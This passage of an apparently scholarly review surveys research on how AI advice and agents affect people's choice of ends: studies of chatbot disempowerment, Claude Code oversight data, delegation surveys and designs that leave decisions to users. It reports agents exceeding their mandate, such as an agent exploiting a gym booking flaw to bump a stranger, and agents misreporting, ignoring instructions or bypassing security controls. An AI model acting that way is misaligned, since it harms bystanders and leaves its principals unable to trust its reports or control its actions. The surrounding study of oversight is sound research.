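Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found in *Tailored to you* that seeking advice from AI can also affect people's stated willingness to seek it from other people. This matters for ends because friends and relatives are often the ones who notice that someone's priorities have changed. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the models remembered earlier conversations or knew the person's answers to a questionnaire. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful they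 found it, depended more on repeated use than on this personalisation.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, came closer to applying the test in Christman's account of autonomy, which is whether people would accept an influence once they knew about it. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. The researchers then revealed Day's goals and strategies. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted and felt manipulated. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, but the study does show that researchers can ask people directly instead of guessing how they would react.

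### An adviser's decision and its reasons

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people to choose among AI advisers in eight everyday dilemmas. Two advisers could recommend the same thing for different reasons. Suppose a mother who cares more about her family than about success asks whether to take a promotion. One adviser tells her to refuse because her children need her, another to refuse because it will leave her free for a bigger job later, and a third to accept because the money will help her look after the children.

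The researchers used a questionnaire to find which of two competing values each person ranked higher, and treated the option that fitted this value as the person's own decision. Participants most often chose to consult the adviser who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of the time), followed by the adviser who matched them on both (31%) and the one who matched only their decision (29%).

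This may mean that people want advisers to start from what they care about and show them something they hadn't considered. If so, that is good news for anyone who wants AI to help people specify their ends. But the experiment gives only weak evidence that people weigh reasons more than decisions. When two advisers made the same recommendation for different reasons, participants showed no clear preference between them (31% against 29%). The questionnaire may also have predicted people's own decisions poorly. A mother who puts family first might still want the promotion, and she would then have picked the third adviser because it agreed with her. Asking people for their own decision before they saw any advice would help settle this.

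Participants were less willing to use any of the advisers as the advisers' role grew. They rejected all of them 12% of the time for advice on a new task, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. The drafting tasks differed from the others, so the fairest comparison is between advising and acting. People who more strongly favored one of the two values in each dilemma were also more likely to refuse advice and drafts. People may therefore not let an AI act on their values even if it shares them.

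### Coaches that help people set goals

An assistant could also help people work out what they want. Following Sheldon and Elliot, researchers could ask whether people who use such an assistant come to pursue more of their goals out of interest or conviction, and whether they keep at those goals for longer.

Trials of AI coaches can succeed on other measures without answering either question. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a coaching app for US college students. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, talks to them and suggests short activities. The researchers tested whether the app raised well-being or protected students against a decline. But a student might feel better because Sunnie helped her cope with a law degree she would be happier leaving.

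In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), participants in a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot logged their meals daily and answered a weekly questionnaire about their mood. Such records can show whether someone is eating differently, but not whether he wants to or is dieting because his brother keeps making remarks.

Asking people about their reasons can be misleading, because a coach that often talks about passion and purpose may teach its users to describe their goals in those terms. Their answers could then improve while their goals stayed the same. But if a trial measured only how long people persisted, a student who left law would count as a failure, so researchers would also have to ask why she left and whether, a year later, she was still glad she had left.

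### Measuring a change in final ends

Few studies follow people long enough to see whether their final ends change. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up for as long as ten months, which is unusual for research on AI persuasion, but they tracked opinions about policies and a small donation. Most of the other experiments lasted between a few minutes and eight weeks.

Even a long experiment could have trouble showing whether someone's final ends have changed. When the bookkeeper takes up nursing, his final end may still be a satisfying life, which he now specifies differently. To find out, researchers could ask what he wants nursing for, and whether he would swap it for another job that gave him the same things. If he wouldn't, he has probably come to want nursing for its own sake. Researchers would need to repeat the questions every few months and compare him with people who hadn't used the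 assistant, because people's ends also change when they marry, fall ill or grow older.

A long trial could test the advantage an option gains when a chatbot mentions it first. Researchers would find two careers that suited each participant about equally well, and toss a coin to decide which one the chatbot mentioned first. Two years later, they would check which career each person had taken up and whether they wanted it for its own sake. They could then tell all the participants about the coin toss and ask whether they minded.

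Suppose 20% of people would take up a career the assistant mentioned second, and 25% would if it came first. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the order made a difference of only one percentage point, as the covert arguments about economic policy did, they would need about 26,000 in each group.

Researchers could start more cheaply by following up with people who have already taken part in a trial. Luettgau and colleagues have transcripts of what the chatbot told their participants, about 95% of whom came back for the first follow-up. Researchers could ask participants who discussed their careers what they are working towards now, and compare their answers with those of participants who talked about hobbies.

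## Records of real use and surveys of what people want to keep

Researchers can study people's conversations with AI to learn how they use it by choice, rather than as instructed in an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and labelled the conversations, and the researchers worked from the labels and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

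### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone situationally disempowered. They use the term for a person who holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that are not authentically their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

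| What goes wrong | In the forest example | What counted as severe in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | An AI assistant convinces her that the forest is only scrubland | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgments | She knows what the forest is, but the assistant pressures her into putting economic needs first | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
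| Actions | She is short of time and has the AI write her public comment, which misstates her position | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI, in several areas of life |

On this definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are no worse off.

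Deferring to someone else needn't disempower people either. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person is in charge. Sharma and colleagues object to deference only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values. Someone could therefore hand over nearly everything and still count as empowered, provided the results matched what she cared about. This is close to Sen's idea of effective power, but a perfectionist would also want to know how she was using her abilities.

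A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than the harm itself. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. Whether this control harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses it. A woman who asks Claude forty times what to say to her boyfriend, and copies out each answer, is in a similar position to the patient. The messages may misrepresent her, or they may finally say what she has wanted to say for years.

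### How often it happens

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. When moderate cases are included, potential to distort actions seems more common than potential to distort beliefs. The researchers analysed about 13,000 conversations with at least moderate potential to distort actions, compared with about 7,200 for beliefs.

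Rates also varied widely by topic. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Software conversations had a rate under 1% and made up roughly 40% of the total, so the overall average understates the rate for people who mostly ask about their relationships.

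Users typically invited these responses from Claude. When a conversation distorted a user's beliefs, Claude had usually agreed emphatically with a suspicion the user already held, such as that colleagues were spying on them, and the suspicion then grew. In cases involving value judgments, users asked outright whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict. In cases involving actions, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote messages ready to send, most often about personal relationships. Some scripts included emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying.

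Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had ended up worse off. In about one conversation in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values. About 50 of them had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then came back upset. They felt the messages hadn't really been them and they should have trusted their own intuition. Signs that users had taken on false beliefs were more common, at about one conversation in 2,100, but most of those users still held the beliefs and had no regrets.

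The regretted messages show what can go wrong when people choose an end and leave the means to AI. Someone who wants to make peace with her mother might ask Claude for the words. But the words of an apology are a constitutive means, and a mother who learned that a chatbot had composed them might not feel that anyone had apologised. It isn't clear how common such regret is, because the researchers could count only users who returned to the same conversation to complain. They also can't say how many scripted messages went well, since users had little reason to report a success.

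### How far to trust the figures

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation. They couldn't tell whether the woman with forty questions had also talked to her sister, or whether she came back the next day with more. Transcripts also usually end before anyone has acted on the advice, though most people in the British trial of personal advice said they had followed what the chatbot recommended. All the users Sharma and colleagues studied had chosen Claude, and other chatbots attract different people and answer them differently.

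The labels are a bigger worry, because Claude was grading its own conversations and the check against human graders was lenient. More than 95% of its labels fell within one level of the human rating, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A conversation that a person rated mild and Claude rated moderate counted as close agreement, even though only moderate and severe cases are included in the rates by topic.

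The cases being counted are so rare that even a few mistakes matter. If Claude wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, that alone would produce about two-thirds of the reported rate. The initial screening step erred in the other direction, discarding roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have been fully graded. The gap between relationships and software is probably too wide to come from mislabelling, though false alarms are more likely in a conversation about feelings than in one about code.

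### A rising trend and higher ratings

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%.

The researchers couldn't settle on a cause for the rise. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise was too gradual for that to be the whole explanation. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or the change may have been mainly in who gave ratings, because people had less reason to give code a thumbs-down as models made fewer basic mistakes, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

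They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across all topics. Even conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were rated above average. Ratings were well below average only when users seemed to have judged or acted against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret.

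### What people hand over to agents

A chatbot can draft a message for the user to send, but an agent can also send it. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied what people asked the agent in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, to do. The Indian Express reports that the researchers examined hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions from July to October 2025, and counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application. About 55% of these requests were for personal use, 30% for work and 16% for education. Most were mundane tasks, such as editing documents, searching for products and changing account settings.

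People can usually hand over tasks like these without changing what they want. But Comet was new, its users were early adopters, and the records don't include tasks they considered handing over but kept. What people delegate also depends on what the product lets them keep control of. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet continues without asking for approval once a task has started, while ChatGPT's agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. A Comet user who never approved a step may have been glad to give up the final say, or may not have had the option to keep it.

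Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring how people and AI divide decisions about ends and means. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

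Anthropic's conclusion that people decide what to build and the agent decides how is roughly right, but Claude still made nearly a third of the planning decisions, and deciding what counts as finished is part of specifying the end. Counting decisions also treats them all as equal. Suppose a clinic manager decides to build a booking system, and Claude decides that patients can't cancel by phone. Each has made one decision, but the decisions aren't equally important, and the patients might disagree with the manager about which mattered more. Many users were also presumably working for a client or an employer who had chosen the end before the session began.

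Users needed to understand the problem to direct the agent well, even if they knew little about code. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. She can tell Claude exactly which rules the accounts must follow, and she notices when its program mishandles the end of the month. When users seemed to be novices at the task, 15% of sessions ended in a success that the researchers could verify, compared with 28% to 33% for users of at least intermediate expertise. Novices also abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%.

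This fits a modest version of Dewey's view that people need to know about means to judge their ends. The accountant can ignore the code because understanding it wouldn't help her decide what she wants, but she does need to understand how a month's accounts are closed. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of a novice was that Claude corrected the user more than the user corrected Claude, which might also happen in a session that was going badly for some other reason.

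### Watching over an agent

People also loosen their grip as they get used to an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it work without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted it more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

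Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users no longer check every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the higher rate of interruption doesn't show that experienced users pay closer attention, because users who approve every step can stop Claude by refusing and so have little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who disliked working this way would probably have quit long before their 750th session.

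In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in only 5% they changed what they were asking for. People can also revise their ends between turns, so the 5% figure doesn't show how often they do so overall. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents have improved much since then, so people may now leave them alone for longer.

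Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, though these records can't show whether those were the right choices to bring to the user.

### When agents depart from what people meant

Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about agents from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent had worked in a way the user didn't expect, and excluded those in which the task was too hard for it. They found 6,623 instances and sorted them into 23 types. The most common complaints were that an agent had kept running without making progress (15%), ignored an explicit instruction (13%), departed from the expected plan (12%) or reported doing things it hadn't done (10%).

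About 4% of the complaints were that an agent had taken a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and about 1% were that it had asked when it should have just continued. People may mind not being consulted more than they mind needless questions, but they may also be less likely to write a post about a needless question.

Complaints were a poor guide to how often each type of failure occurs. Mittal and colleagues showed examples of failures to 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers, and asked whether they had encountered anything similar. How often users had encountered a type of failure was unrelated to the number of complaints about it on Reddit. Users' unprompted recall was also unreliable. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology said they had encountered it from an agent, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when the researchers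 first asked them to recall a failure.

Participants also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. For example, only five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, but other participants' agents may have done so undetected. Checking an agent's work at the end may therefore not be enough for people to stay in charge.

In August 2026, news outlets reported that an Australian man's agent had bypassed a limit after he asked it to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent told the man that he had moved from fourth place to third. He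 asked it to put the stranger back, and it replied that it couldn't.

The man chose the end himself, and there was nothing wrong with it, but he hadn't authorised the means. He probably wouldn't have thought to forbid them, since people who ask a friend to get them into a class don't add that the friend mustn't cancel anyone else's place. By contrast, people in the dice experiments who turned the dial towards profit could have guessed that the program would lie. A waiting list is also a bottleneck, because one person moves up when another drops out. In that way it resembles the hallway where the simulated assistant trapped a bystander.

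ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, responded by advising people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions. Joining a waiting list probably seemed low-risk to the man. He could object only because the agent told him how it had got him to third place. If it had reported only his new position, he would have been pleased.

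### What people say they want to keep

Researchers usually have to ask people which tasks they would rather keep, because records of use show what people have already handed over. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US respondents about nine tasks each, one from each of nine areas of life, drawn from a set of 45. For each task, respondents said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole thing. They answered "none" 16% of the time and "the entire amount" 15% of the time, and the remaining answers fell in between.

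People were most keen to hand over travel and communication, and least keen to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none". For communication, 25% wanted the AI to do everything. This may not conflict with the regret Claude's users felt about scripted messages, because the survey's tasks included translation and scheduling appointments, which have little in common with a message to a former partner.

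People who worried more that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Each extra point of worry went with wanting 0.08 points less automation, on a scale from 0 to 4, so people with extreme worry would want only about a third of a point less than people with none. Each extra point of trust in the AI went with wanting 0.47 points more.

These numbers may understate how much people care about doing things themselves. Wheeler and colleagues compared people who were equally willing to let an AI take the lead. If finding a task fulfilling makes people less willing to do that, the comparison hides part of the effect. The question was also demanding. Maya, who hesitated to let an agent write up her therapy journal, could want to write it herself without believing that her life would be less exciting if she didn't.

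Respondents who wanted at least some help described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task, and two-thirds asked it to help or work alongside them, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user. Wheeler and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final decision. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

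The 8.8% probably underestimates how many people want the final say. Nobody prompted respondents to mention it, and many may have taken it for granted. The researchers also didn't ask this question of people who wanted no AI involvement, who presumably wanted to keep all the control. Still, the figure gives some reason to doubt that keeping the final decision is what people think of first when they imagine using an agent.

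*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) studied 844 tasks in 104 US occupations, drawing on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought technically necessary.

The workers weren't necessarily wrong. The experts were judging what it takes to get a task done, whereas a worker may also have been thinking about which parts of the job she enjoys, or whether she would still have a job. An illustrator might say she wants to keep drawing whether she loves it or needs the money, but we would need to know which to predict what she would do if her income were secure. The experts' judgments have probably also become outdated faster than the workers' reasons, because agents can do much more now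 than in early 2025.

### Why people might like what they say they don't want

The surveys and the ratings seem to conflict. People say they want to stay involved, and some insist on making the final decision, yet Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations in which they had handed over their judgment. One explanation is weakness of will. People may believe they should decide for themselves but take the easy answer when one is offered.

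A few users do fit that description. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the people who depended most heavily on Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first, and kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. But these were extreme cases, often people in distress, and the higher ratings have several other possible explanations.

The survey and the ratings came from different people answering different questions. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were imagining tasks, while the ratings came from Claude users who had just finished a conversation and chose to rate it. People who ask a chatbot to decide for them probably want that more than the average survey respondent does, and if it decides, they get what they asked for. Nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that helped them work out what they thought.

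People can want the final say over a message and still be content for someone else to write it. The woman who sends her boyfriend messages written by Claude might feel that she had kept the final decision, because she presses "send" herself. She could truthfully say in a survey that nothing goes out without her approval. Sharma and colleagues would still flag her conversation, because they were looking at how much of the deciding and composing she had left to Claude.

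Other users may not have known that anything was wrong. If Claude has just assured a man that his neighbours are plotting against him, he has no reason to click thumbs-down, because he thinks he has learned something true. The ratings fit this explanation fairly well, since they stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and fell when users could see that a message had gone badly.

Some deference is also sensible. A father whose baby has a fever at two in the morning may want an instruction, not help clarifying his values, and he would probably say the same a month later. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If so, it would be a mistake to treat every such conversation as a loss.

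Survey respondents can also ask for more control without doing the work it requires, and approving every step of a long task can take all afternoon. The Claude Code users who stopped approving each action may have wanted control as much as ever and found a less tiresome way to keep it. Research described in The Indian Express suggests a similar compromise, as people were more willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy. Too little autonomy made an agent seem less useful, and too much reduced people's sense of freedom and control.

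A company could distinguish between some of these explanations by showing users their own conversations a month after they rated them. The father with the feverish baby would probably stand by his thumbs-up. The man with the neighbours might withdraw his if he had since learned that there was no plot. Anyone who gave in to temptation should be able to say that they had misgivings at the time.

Without that information, a thumbs-up looks the same whatever the reason for it. Developers have long used such feedback in training, often through a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices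 were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The model hadn't learned the users' apparent taste for such replies, but it also did little to steer Claude away from them.

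## Tests of designs meant to leave goal-setting to people

Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations that might be taking decisions out of their hands, so developers have to prevent this through design instead of relying on ratings. An assistant can stop writing when it gets to a decision, ask before it acts, or prompt its user to reflect. A hospital or bank can also divide the work so that staff still have to use their own judgment. Researchers have tested some of these designs on people, while others exist only as proposals or as rules in a developer's published guidelines.

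### Stopping at decision points

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long block of suggested code and then have to repair the one part that rests on a wrong guess about what they wanted. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to stop before it has to guess. Their method, Empower, needs no ratings from users. It takes a finished text, cuts it at a random point, and has a language model estimate how likely each following token was. (A token is a word or part of a word.) It multiplies these probabilities together and finds the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold:

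$$i^* = \max\{\, i : P(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) > 2^{-\eta} \,\}$$

The assistant learns to write those *i*\* tokens and then stop. A larger η (eta) lowers the threshold and lets it write more.

Suppose that a daughter's note to her father begins "Dear Dad, thank", and continues "you for a lovely lunch".

| Next word | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| you | 0.9 | 0.9 |
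| for | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| lovely | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| lunch | 0.6 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.25 (η = 2), the assistant would learn to add "you for a lovely" and let her fill in what was lovely. Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.8 in their simulations, which would have stopped it after "for". In their study with people, the threshold was about 0.06, so it would have written all five words and continued.

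In the simulations, a second language model played the programmer and attempted 554 competition problems. It solved 17.6% of them with help from a small assistant trained using Empower, compared with 7.0% under the best alternative way of training or limiting the same assistant. With a different model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%, and 11.2% with an assistant that had learned to stop at random points. So where the assistant stops seems to matter, not only how much it writes. But one of the other assistants gained very little (21.8% against 19.8%). The researchers also told the simulated programmer to accept any suggestion that helped and didn't introduce a bug, which real programmers may not do.

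Eighteen people then tried the method. Each spent 25 minutes on a short programming problem alone, and then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy the Empower assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from the Empower assistant.

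By those percentages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. The main benefit may therefore have been that people had roughly 120 fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore. Testing whether they valued the stopping points themselves would require comparing Empower with an assistant that interrupted just as rarely and briefly but stopped at random, as the researchers did in the simulations. The researchers also set the participants' goal, so the study can't show whether the design helps people set their own.

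### Predictable choices that still matter

Predictability is a doubtful guide to which choices to leave to people. "I do" is highly predictable at a wedding, but the marriage depends on it, and the couple wouldn't want the registrar to say it for them. The answer scores close to zero on the version of empowerment behind this method, because someone who already knows it learns almost nothing from hearing it. Klyubin's original formula counts what a person could do, so a bride who could say "I don't" has a full bit of empowerment. Ellis and colleagues use what people actually tend to do, so a firm habit counts as having little influence.

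The opposite mistake is also possible, because the name a programmer gives a variable can be hard to predict but make no difference to how the program runs.

Neither mistake does much harm in a programming exercise, where the user can delete a wrong suggestion. But Ellis and colleagues also suggest that agents could predict when a user would take an action and take it for them. The daughter rings her father every Sunday at six. An agent that sent him her usual news at five to six would have predicted her action correctly and removed her reason to ring. Even in the thank-you note, "lovely" was the likely word, but perhaps the lunch was strained, and she might have admitted this to herself while looking for a better word.

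### Asking before acting

An assistant can also ask people what they want. Ellis and colleagues avoided this because questions interrupt people, but an interruption may be worthwhile if a wrong guess would do harm. OpenAI gives several examples in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, updated in October 2026. In one, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model has seen from an old order that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI says the model should ask whether to add a note for the restaurant, and counts it as a mistake either to ignore the allergy or to tell the restaurant without asking.

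For longer tasks, the model should first agree on limits with the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a model planning a business trip to London, which proposes a budget of up to $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings. It mustn't exceed those limits even if it thinks the user would benefit. In another example, a user wants the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means possible, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model mustn't invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. In the dice experiments, people who turned a dial towards profit never had to acknowledge that they were asking for a lie. A model that followed OpenAI's rule would show them that their goal required lying and let them decide again.

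Asking is harder when a person's request conflicts with their own earlier instructions. In a third example, a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. OpenAI says the model should check, and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. This approach favours people's freedom to drop a goal over their ability to keep to it, and thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. In Frankfurt's terms, the user wants not to be moved by the craving, and one question may not help much against it. But a rule that nobody can override at the time would also bind someone who has sensibly changed their mind.

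### When approval becomes routine

Many agents stop for approval before they take a sensitive action. This protects people only if they read what they approve. The records from Claude Code show that many experienced users give up these approvals, but they don't show whether the users who keep them still pay attention.

It is likely, but not yet shown, that people who have to press "approve" hundreds of times start doing it by reflex. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of supervision. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research on self-driving cars in which drivers who trusted the system more took longer to react, and a study of consultants whose problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. In both cases, people's main job was to catch a machine's mistakes, which is hard to concentrate on when mistakes are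 rare.

One remedy is to ask people less often. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter checks on steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. They also want agents to question requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context, and they think it is crucial to find out how many agents one person can oversee without becoming tired and careless. They haven't tested these proposals.

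Requiring an agent to ask before taking actions that are hard to undo is a good way to prevent accidents, but it doesn't reliably leave the choice of ends to people. The daughter's agent could cancel the bridge club booking with one message, so under this rule it didn't need to ask her first. But the booking decided what "less lonely" would mean for her father, and she was unlikely to reconsider once he had started going.

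Suppose an agent makes forty choices a month for a person, and five of them affect her real goals. If it asks about all forty and she reads only one request in four properly, she will probably notice one of the five. If it asks only about the choices it considers doubtful, and it recognises four of the five, she can notice four. Asking less often is therefore better for her as long as the agent picks out the important choices more reliably than she would if it asked about everything. She can't easily check this, because she never sees the choices it didn't ask about.

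### Prompting people to reflect

Koralus wants AI to ask people good questions, so that they reach their own views by answering them. Buijsman and colleagues recommend a more modest version called positive friction, in which designers make a product slightly less smooth to use at certain points so that people notice what they are doing. They argue that people can tell whether a change in their values fits who they are only if they can become aware of the change. Prompts to reflect might make people aware of it, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed on whether such prompts work.

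OpenAI asks for something similar when a user is about to send an angry email. The model can help the user think and point out that they may regret sending it, but it must not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An agent that used Empower's predictions to act for people would have trouble meeting that standard.

An agent's questions can also steer people's choices. If the daughter's agent asks "Are you sure?" before each visit to her father but never before a coach trip, she may start to visit less, even though each question seems considerate. The agent could ask about both, but she would then have twice as many questions to answer and more reason to turn them off.

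Another approach is to have people form a judgment before they see any advice. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast-cancer screening trial that did something close to this. Two radiologists normally examine each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and an AI system examined it independently, and the radiologist never saw the AI's opinion, so she couldn't rely on it. The patient went for further tests if either of them found a possible cancer. This procedure saved a good deal of work and improved detection.

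The trial measured how well the pair detected cancer, and whether a scan shows cancer doesn't depend on what the radiologist wants. In the equivalent test for a personal goal, the daughter would write down what she hopes her father's week will include before the agent shows her a shortlist. If she wrote "someone to talk to about Mum", she would notice that the bereavement group was missing from the shortlist.

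Researchers could adapt the set-up of *Give Me a Choice* (2024), in which participants resolved problems with a drone by choosing among six actions. For most participants, simulated AI support greyed out and disabled the actions it didn't recommend. In a new trial, an assistant could hide some of the options for a decision in participants' own lives. Half of the participants would write down their aims first, and the researchers would compare how often each half asked for an option that wasn't on the list.

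### Keeping skill and judgment at work

Buijsman and colleagues focus mainly on professionals' autonomy within a single field. A doctor could lose her competence to judge medical cases, or come to hold medical values that aren't really her own, and still run the rest of her life well. They accept some losses, since a programmer who writes less code unaided but achieves more with AI may be better off. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions, and about values changing unnoticed.

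The first threat to competence is that AI systems rarely show when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient moved during a scan, and pilots learn what each warning light means, but a user of an AI system often gets a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. In the studies Buijsman and colleagues review, popular kinds of AI explanation did not make people better at rejecting wrong answers.

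Buijsman and colleagues suggest warnings instead. A system could alert the doctor when a patient is unlike the cases it learned from, and point out facts it hasn't taken into account. NarxCare, which American doctors use to predict whether a patient may be addicted to opioids, counts every painkiller in the patient's purchase history, including those bought for pets. A note that some of the prescriptions came from a vet would give the doctor a reason to doubt the score. Buijsman and colleagues expect such warnings to help, but they say that the evidence is still lacking.

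NarxCare also shows that people can have the right to make the final decision and still have little control. Doctors are free to prescribe more than the system advises, but it labels those who do as overprescribers, and they could lose their licence or face prosecution. Adding a prompt or an approval button would not give these doctors much more control.

The second recommendation is to give people and AI separate work. When a car's controls only nudged drivers, by changing the pressure in the pedal and the pull of the wheel, they were still driving and reacted as quickly as they would have without help. The radiologist in the screening trial was also still reading scans. *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that the role people give to AI remains crucial even when the system shows how uncertain it is. Where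 the work has to be shared, people could regularly practise without AI, as pilots practise without automation. Whether that would preserve their judgment about AI's mistakes is an open question.

Separate roles cost money, because they give up some of the labour that AI could save. They also do less to protect values. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system, and they kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If a hospital's system consistently ranked length of life above comfort, a doctor might absorb that ranking in the same way. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that systems should adapt to each user's values, so that users don't adapt to the system. But a system that fits the doctor's values perfectly will seldom give her a reason to reconsider them. She would need a system that both fits her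 values and sometimes challenges them, and nobody yet knows how much it should do of each.

### Measuring what assistants do

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants support people's agency, which they define as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting. They chose six behaviours and had a language model write thousands of messages from imaginary users. The same model rated the messages for quality, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones for each behaviour. They sent these to 25 models, and another language model graded the replies.

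| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | 24% |
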